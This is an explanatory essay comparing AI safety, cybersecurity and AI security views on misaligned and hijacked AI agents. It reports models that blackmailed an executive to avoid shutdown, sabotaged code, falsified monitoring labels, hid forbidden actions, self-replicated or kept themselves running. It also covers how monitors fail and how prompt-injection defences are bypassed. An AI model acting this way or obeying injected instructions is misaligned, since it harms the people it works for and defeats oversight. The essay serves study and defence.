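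An AI agent starts with access that a human intruder usually has to break in to get, because its user has given it the files, passwords and permission to run programs that it needs for its job. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" therefore describes language models as possible "insider threats". In its best-known fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's e-mail learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. The scenario was contrived, but the models found the blackmail material in messages they had permission to read, without breaking into anything.

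Some of the defences companies use against disloyal employees, such as requiring two people to approve a payment, should also work on AI agents. But while one employee may report another, two copies of a model have the same weights, so if one has a bad aim, the other probably has it too. This is a serious problem for a company that uses one copy to watch another. Anthropic's alignment blog lists case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for AI monitoring.

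### Controls that may stop working

Hubinger supports controls such as monitoring and restricted permissions as a second layer of defence that gives more time for research. The disagreement is about how long these controls will remain effective. In the worst-case formula, *A* (here the actions open to the model) grows as the model becomes more capable, even if the developer changes nothing else. A control that blocked every harmful action available to last year's model may therefore miss some available to this year's.

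*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, observes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect them to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will be, and the essay warns that different methods may fail at about the same time. If so, adding more methods helps less than it appears to, just as a backup system helps little if an intruder can reach both it and the main system.

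Developers look for trouble by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this important control already seems to be weakening. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why this should get harder as models improve. He argues that a more capable model can act better during a test but is not clearly better at not thinking about the test. His argument is a reason to try these monitors, but they may still not work in time.

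Amodei applies the same reasoning to the July intrusion, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He argues that "a swarm that possessed greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have been catastrophic. He worries that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though cybersecurity practitioners dispute this forecast. It is easier to defend the more general claim that if capability improves faster than alignment, the same fault does more damage each time. He therefore wants companies to slow down while alignment research catches up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little about these risks from them.

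Hubinger was blunter when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, but Lichtenberg (2026) rightly cautions in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a large audience is not evidence for a claim.

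Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. This is compatible with Hubinger's estimate only because Hubinger doubts that anyone yet knows all the right choices.

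### Whether alignment training generalises

This argument would be much weaker if good behaviour in training reliably carried over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using the blackmail scenario and two similar ones in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail work, so they could not have learned about the test from their training text.

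The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

However, direct training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the problem was solved. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

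Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant is not tempted and takes no action, so the conversations look little like the tests. Training on them matched the best result of the direct approach with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

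In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered agents that use tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation well.

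*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that fixes can generalise. AI agents developed training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

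Lindsey gave a less favourable assessment in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they knew were off limits, or at least actions their developers had disallowed. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every new production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods have not been enough by themselves.

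These findings are compatible. Some alignment training clearly carries over to new situations, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict which training will, or how far. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and do not claim that the methods prevent reward hacking. The successes also come from tests that someone could score. Hubinger is most worried about behaviour that nobody can score, where a model that has learned a principle may look the same as one that has learned to recognise tests.

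### Whether the catastrophe is assumed

A very capable model with the wrong aims would not necessarily kill everyone. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that people who predict extinction try to prove that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, then take the rest for granted. Their scenarios, he writes, contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks they treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always finds a way to win. He argues that an AI building its own industrial civilisation would have to haul enormous amounts of material around the world, and that preparations for a worldwide attack would be hard to hide.

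Safety researchers reply that the danger is the conclusion of an argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Amodei has made a version of Kaveh's charge, calling it a "hidden assumption" that an AI would pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* answered that pessimists had argued carefully for this claim.

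The charge that nobody has derived the catastrophe is unfair, but some parts of the derivation are stronger than others. There is a general argument that a misaligned superintelligence would want resources that people use. Kaveh is right that we cannot infer from its superior intelligence how quickly it could get them, because that depends on factories, transport and detection. His objection is weaker against Amodei's botnet, because software can spread without ships or factories.

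The step about goals is also open to challenge. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers can avoid disaster without getting a model's values exactly right. But they still need to know which situations matter and how the model will behave in them, so the question of how training generalises remains.

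Predicting near-certain extinction requires great confidence in each of the four claims in *The Problem*. Predicting a risk above 10% does not, although Hubinger's estimate also requires the whole sequence to happen within a decade. If each claim has a 60% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At 95% each, it is about 81%.

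Optimists also have to defend a chain of claims. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill responded that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a 10% chance of ruin and that he was not arguing against one.

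## Why cybersecurity practitioners trust established controls

Cybersecurity practitioners expect controls to fail. Passwords leak, employees click on bad links, and software ships with flaws that nobody finds for years. The profession has therefore spent decades designing systems to limit the damage from any one failure. When practitioners hear that an AI agent might get past a restriction, many ask what the agent could reach next, who would notice, and how quickly they could cut it off.

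### Planning for an intruder who gets in

The usual goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Lin and colleagues also use to define a secure AI system. These goals compete, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. If a hospital locks an account after one wrong password, it protects confidentiality, but a doctor who mistypes can't open the patient's records.

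Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that the job requires. A payroll program needs to read salaries but not e-mail, so an intruder who takes it over gets the salaries but must find another way to go further. The rule works the same way whether the program has a bug, a thief controls it, or it is a model pursuing its own aim. This may be why many practitioners feel they can do their work before anyone has solved alignment. *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* (Ivezic, 2026) separates whether an AI tries to take power, which depends on alignment, from whether it can, which depends on security.

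Monitoring means recording what accounts and programs do and looking for anything odd, such as a payroll program that contacts a foreign server at night. Intruders usually need several steps, and each step is a chance to catch them. If an intrusion takes five steps, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, the intruder goes unnoticed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Fairly weak controls can therefore combine into a decent defence. The calculation fails if the intruder can switch off the logging system, because that disables all five alarms at once.

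Incident response starts when an alarm turns out to be real. The team isolates the affected machines, cancels stolen passwords, removes the intruder and restores what it can from backups. Forensic investigators then use logs and other traces to work out what happened, so that the same method doesn't work again.

Most practitioners try to manage risk rather than eliminate it. If a company expects one break-in every ten years, at a cost of $1 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Spending $500,000 a year to prevent the break-in would be a waste, and the company might do better to buy insurance. This reasoning is closer to the average-loss formula than to the worst-case one, even though there is an attacker. Someone running a company network has a limited budget and can't always design for the worst case, as a cryptographer may.

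Much of the disagreement with AI safety researchers comes from a limit of this method. Incident response depends on people being able to restore the backups and learn from the mistake afterwards. They have been able to do so after nearly every break-in so far, but could not after the catastrophe that Hubinger fears.

### Securing what is already here

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He thinks the 2026 break-ins by AI agents deserve serious attention. But in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), he says he sees "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". In his account, these arguments go from AI hacking everything to controlling everything to killing everyone. He calls this magical thinking and says the steps don't add up.

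An intruder who can read a water company's e-mail cannot necessarily operate its pumps, and one who stops the pumps has caused an emergency that engineers know how to handle. Guerrero-Saade also worries about wasted attention when businesses and the maintainers of open-source software should be hardening their systems. His objection is strong against anyone who infers extinction from a list of break-ins, but weaker against Hubinger, who worries mainly about how training on long tasks affects a model's goals.

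Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions, detect unusual behaviour and build stronger safeguards into the systems around them. He admits that these controls make agents slower and less capable, a trade-off he calls familiar in cybersecurity. But companies may be unwilling to accept it, because an agent that has to wait for approval is slower than a competitor's agent that doesn't, and a company facing a deadline may turn the control off.

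The fullest statement of the practitioners' view is *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026), by Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer and chief of research at the training company SANS. Lee argues that cybersecurity's job is to secure existing systems, not to predict whether humanity will survive the next five years. He compares AI to a teenager learning to drive. AI safety teaches the rules of the road, while cybersecurity makes sure the brakes and seatbelts work. The only sure way to prevent a crash is to keep the teenager out of the car. Similarly, an old joke in his field holds that a computer buried at the bottom of the ocean would be perfectly secure but useless.

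Lee's most practical argument is his strongest. If a model lies to its operators or breaks out of a test environment, he wants people trained in handling evidence to establish a timeline and to contain and assess the damage. He objects to treating such an event as a "personality quirk to study", and complains that few forensic and incident-response specialists take part in AI companies' evaluations and that none were at a Senate briefing on AI risk. An investigation would be useful whichever community is right about the cause.

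Some of his other arguments are weaker. He suggests judging how strongly people believe in a 10% risk of extinction by asking who has cashed out a retirement account. But someone who sincerely believes in that risk still sees a 90% chance of needing a pension. He also recalls the warning that children who sat too close to the television would go blind. As he says, close work did contribute to short-sightedness, but the children didn't go blind. He could just as easily have chosen a warning that came true.

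### Faster and cheaper, but familiar

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations prevent and handle attacks, provides better evidence. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, covers what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs originally built for red teaming that let a model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

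The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It found that the tools gave attackers no capability they could not already get. It said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

The pace had changed. Compared with a human attacker, an agent works faster, searches more exhaustively, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run at scale. In minutes, it can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This undermines the common practice of managing risk by leaving minor weaknesses alone because nobody is likely to find them. Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, had attributed the growing risk to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks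 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He said that AI had not created new ways to attack them. The NCSC's statement about his warning, *Cyber chief*, blames years of "tech on the cheap".

This is good evidence that established controls still work against the attacks of late 2026. It is weaker evidence that organisations are safe, because many have ignored the same advice for years and now have less time to follow it. The figures also cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so a quiet attack that used an unknown flaw would be the least likely to appear in them. The NCSC found the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier.

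Defenders may not be able to match attackers' pace by using AI themselves. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had already argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. Autonomous defences were not mature enough to rely on. The difference makes sense, since an attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, while a defensive agent's mistake could take a hospital's servers offline.

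The agency's tone changed a week after the November post. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that this was because two models had solved the hardest hacking range, or simulated network, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The range's builders had planted no flaw for the models to find.

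Yet the advice was still conventional: expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Patching cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported, so if models become good at finding such flaws, practitioners will depend more on controls that work even when the flaw is unknown. An attacker on the internet cannot directly reach a machine that is not connected to it, and least privilege limits the damage from any break-in. The result weakens the claim that AI offers attackers nothing new, but it gives organisations more reason to adopt the controls that practitioners already recommend.

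### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei's warning about a botnet was more tentative than some of the headlines about it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his full sentence, in which he says "my worry" is that a swarm "could be capable" of such a takeover in six to 12 months, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He published the warning in September 2026, so the period he had in mind begins in March 2027.

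Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this "is not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would exploit its targets, how the botnet would persist on the internet, or how it would escape law enforcement.

All three omissions matter. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies. One flaw would therefore not give an attacker access to all of it. Keeping access is also difficult, because owners patch, restart and replace their machines. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made of hijacked cameras and video recorders, attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Reddit and Netflix were unreachable for most of a day before they came back. Mirai's creators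 pleaded guilty the following year.

A large botnet is also hard to hide. If it breaks into 100 companies and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the probability that none of them notices is about 0.6%. A company that does notice can tell the others what to look for. But Lee cautions that once defenders publish a detection method, someone can use a model to develop a countermeasure overnight.

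Lee's own objection is that an AI botnet costs money to run because it "has to think", whereas Mirai's cameras cost the attacker nothing. If the botnet uses a commercial model, the provider meters and logs its activity and can shut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, someone has to supply the computing power. Lee told Sabin that either arrangement puts a clear limit on the botnet that earlier botnets never had.

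The need for model access and computing power probably does limit attackers, but the limit looks rather weak. The NCSC found that attackers were already buying access through illegal resellers and that their agents were cheap to run. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, has seen attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards stopped them. Attackers can also steal computing power, so that someone else pays for it. Lee notes that nobody has published what the July intrusion at Hugging Face cost to run, but he has figures for the investigation and cleanup. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, spent roughly $400,000 on model access to reconstruct what the agents did, and OpenAI reported using three million hours of computing on its own cleanup, worth perhaps $4 million to $15 million. These are defenders' costs, however, and an attack can cost much less than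 investigating it.

Ciaran Martin's reply shows that Amodei published a forecast without the argument needed to assess it, but not that the forecast is false. Anyone who knew a workable method would have a good reason not to publish it, although Amodei could have described one to governments in private. Law enforcement may also be less of an obstacle than it was for Mirai, because police can seize servers but may have nobody to arrest if no human gave the order.

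The forecast also claims both that a swarm could take over the whole internet and that it could cause enormous damage. The second claim is easier to believe. A takeover seems very difficult, and Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". But Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

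Later events have supported this more modest fear. Lee wrote in September that nobody hands a spying operation to an agent if it depends on staying hidden for years. By late October, according to *The internet's Wuhan moment* (Azhar, 2026), Microsoft had reported that a Chinese state-aligned group used a swarm of agents to break into accounts. Breaking into accounts is very different from hiding in a network for years, so Lee may still be right. But the group evidently found swarms useful within weeks of the dispute.

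### Could a model copy itself out of reach?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once a company had deployed it, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that the best models run on extremely expensive machines that are "functionally supercomputers". Because these exist almost exclusively in data centres, he saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run outside them.

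Arithmetic supports much of Tait's answer. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. A typical home computer has perhaps 16 gigabytes, and a hijacked camera has too little to be useful. A data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, might have 80 gigabytes, so a single copy would need 13 of them, connected closely enough to work together. A thousand copies would need 13,000.

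The size of the model also gives defenders time. If a data centre let only ten gigabytes a day out of the machines that hold the weights, copying this model would take 100 days, unless someone compressed it or got around the limit. Such a limit is an ordinary security control, and it works even if defenders don't know the model's aims.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment in which models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack further machines. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes it as reportedly the first known demonstration of its kind. According to The Slop's *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, the setup was deliberately permissive, and one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, is small enough to run on a single high-end GPU. Its 27 billion weights take up about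 27 gigabytes at one byte each.

Tait could fairly reply that he meant the most capable models, and that a model this small is much less dangerous. But his argument depends on how much hardware a given level of ability requires, and that amount may fall. If the memory needed for some skill halved every year, a model that takes 16 GPUs today would fit on one after four years. In Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, makes a more careful version of Coxon's claim. He says we are "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, which implies that we have not reached it.

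A model could also get beyond its developer's control while running in a data centre. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology. He said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that an AI could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines. It might pay for them itself, or run at the expense of customers who don't know it is there. Cloud companies rent out the equipment Tait describes, so Tait's answer rules out most of the world's computers but not those best suited to running the model.

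Aguirre concludes that "they can't unplug you", which goes too far in the other direction. The owner of a rented machine can turn it off after finding out what is running on it. In the cloud scenario, the outcome depends on how quickly providers notice unusual customers and stolen accounts. Providers have some practice, because criminals already steal cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency.

Tait's argument doesn't cover a model that never leaves the AI company. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, worries about agents that secretly keep themselves running inside the company, where the right hardware is already available. The company would then depend on the permissions and monitoring that Hartman recommends, and Cotra thinks the agents might compromise the monitoring.

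## Why AI security researchers say the models are insecure

Least privilege and monitoring limit the damage an attacker can do with a hijacked AI agent. AI security researchers study the hijacking itself, and after more than a decade of attacks on machine learning they still have no reliable way to prevent it. The early attacks were on programs that label pictures, but the agents of 2026 have much the same weakness.

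### From altered pictures to hijacked agents

In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues described evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a trained classifier. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then found that the change to a picture could be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. It breaks the integrity of the model's output because it lets the attacker influence the label.

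A toy classifier shows how tiny changes to an image can change a model's answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "rifle" if the total is above zero. If camera noise moves every number up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.04. An attacker who knows the weights can move each number by the same 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. Nothing cancels, so the total rises by 15. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they too can handle random noise well and handle changes of the same size badly when an attacker chooses them, so their average loss can be low while their worst-case loss is high.

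The trick also works on physical objects. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) mentions glasses that fooled facial recognition and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. Attackers often don't need access to the target model, because an attack developed on one model tends to work on others that do a similar job.

Data poisoning breaks the integrity of the training data. Developers take much of their data from the open web and can't check it all, so an attacker can plant examples there. Rescorla cites a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 planted examples were enough to poison a model.

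Extraction attacks break the confidentiality of training data by getting a model to reproduce parts of it. Qi and colleagues list them alongside inference attacks, which can reveal, for example, whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

Prompt injection, named in 2022, compromises the integrity of an agent's actions and often the confidentiality of the data it can read. The stakes are higher than with a classifier because an agent that follows the wrong instructions can delete files or send them to a stranger.

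### Why nobody can simply patch a model

A programmer can usually fix a reported flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, then check that the attack no longer works. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns web developers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw they know well. Many of them expect that prompt injection can be fixed the same way because the two look similar.

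SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL may get the database to run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely have the flaw.

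Language models have no such separation. The model receives the user's instructions and the document it is processing as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the parts, but Rescorla notes that these don't reliably prevent confusion. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Training can make it favour the developer's instructions over instructions in a document, but doesn't enforce this as a fixed rule the way the database does.

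Developers also can't fix a model by rewriting faulty lines, as they would with ordinary software. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training has adjusted together, and nobody can identify the ones responsible for a particular mistake. A developer can retrain the model on examples of an attack, but can't be sure how it will respond to a different wording. Rescorla notes that even inputs very similar to the training examples can produce unexpected behaviour.

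Checking a fix is harder too, because many models can respond differently to the same input. Suppose an attack worked every time before retraining and works on 2% of attempts afterward. A tester who tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and may declare the flaw fixed. An attacker who can try it a thousand times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

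David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, only make it rarer and less harmful. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

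### How well the defences hold

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

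The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defence. Specialists in image classifiers had learned to distrust such tests years earlier. In a 2017 paper at the AISec workshop, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested worse now than image defences were a decade ago.

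Simple algorithms beat people at fooling image classifiers, but people are still better than algorithms at fooling language models. On a selection of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time.

These tests measure whether a determined attacker can break a defence, and the researchers deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power. The success rates don't predict how often ordinary criminals will succeed. A filter that stops only lazy attackers is still worth having if nobody relies on it alone, as Nasr and colleagues accept.

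Later work supports their main point and suggests an exception. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with a method that needs few resources and rewrites attacks to suit each defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which runs outside the model and checks an agent's proposed actions against a policy.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
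|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 0% | 28% (*AutoDojo*) |
| Progent | Checks actions outside the model | 4.2% | No higher (*Adaptive Evaluation*) |

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 28% in *AutoDojo*. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the same defence can evidently look perfect, mediocre or poor depending on how hard the tester tries. Progent's improvement is large, since 25.8% of attacks succeeded without it, but the result calls for caution because the adapted attack was a single handwritten template. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences built into the surrounding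 system gave real protection.

A large public competition gives a better comparison of the models themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

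Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and its final reply revealed this in almost half of those cases.

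The results also varied widely by scenario, which the averages don't show. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in all. They broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios and never succeeded in the other 24. A company using the model would want to know which group its own application resembles. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, which suggests the models share some underlying weakness.

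Newer models can be better at resisting attacks. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, contestants had no chance to adapt their attacks to the newer model.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents doing longer jobs, such as fixing bugs or installing software by typing commands into a computer. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Some of these models were small or several years old, so the average is a poor guide to how secure the best ones are. On a subset of cases where attacks usually worked, filters designed for chatbots still let through about 44%. Stricter instructions to the agent worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models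 then did their legitimate work less well. An attacker who adapted to those instructions could probably succeed more often.

Training against a changing set of attacks may be more promising than training against a fixed one. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that existing training methods teach a model to spot the usual wording of an attack, so it misses a harmful request that looks like a normal step in the job and takes effect several steps later. Their method trains the model alongside a program that keeps searching for attacks the model still misses, and they report an 88.5% cut in successful attacks. Image researchers had already reached the same conclusion after finding that only this kind of training gave meaningful protection, and only against the types of attack it included.

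Attacks that succeed may also go unnoticed. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that a detector substantially reduced successful attacks on four models. Adding warnings to the prompt helped inconsistently, and none of the warnings made the remaining attacks easier for the user to notice.

### Objections from the neighbouring communities

Some cybersecurity practitioners regard all this as ordinary application security. An agent is a program that handles untrusted input, and their profession has dealt with such programs for decades. Much of the best current advice supports this view. David C recommends using conventional software to limit what the agent can do, logging its actions and watching for failed attempts. He also cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to that outsider's. An agent that has just read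 a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

This is least privilege, and a good cybersecurity team can apply it without knowing how a model works. But the team needs to know that the model can't be trusted to tell instructions from data, and David C finds that people with experience of web security often assume it can. The rule also makes an assistant less useful, because many people want one precisely so that it can read a message from outside and then act on it with their authority.

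Limits on a model's actions also don't help when the harm is in its answer. Rescorla's example is a scientific paper containing a hidden instruction for an AI reviewer to give it a good review. In 2025 a researcher found such text in 18 papers on a preprint site. The reviewing system needs permission to give good reviews, so a policy that checks its actions has nothing to block. Preventing this attack requires making the model itself harder to fool, and ordinary application security has no method for that.

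Some AI safety researchers complain that AI security work is short-term. It deals with today's products and the companies that use them, while Hubinger worries about future systems with aims of their own. The complaint is fair for many individual results. A filter tested on a 2024 model may be useless two years later, and a model that resisted every prompt injection could still have bad aims.

The underlying problem has lasted longer than any of the models, though, and greater capability doesn't seem to fix it. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's score on a hard science test was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, and the link could not be distinguished from chance. Nguyen and colleagues also found a weak link. If this continues, a far more capable agent could have excellent aims and still carry out a stranger's instructions.

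Another reason to start early, according to Qi and colleagues, is that researchers who learn to protect guardrails now will have better methods when the answers those guardrails block become dangerous. This work may also help safety researchers who want to restrict a misaligned model, because AI security researchers have long watched restrictions fail against intelligent opponents.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

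All the work described so far is AI security in the sense of securing AI systems. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reports that experts agree on roughly this meaning. People also use the term to mean using AI for attack or defence, which Schneier calls security with AI. A third meaning, narrower than the first, is protecting the weights of the most advanced models from thieves, especially foreign governments.

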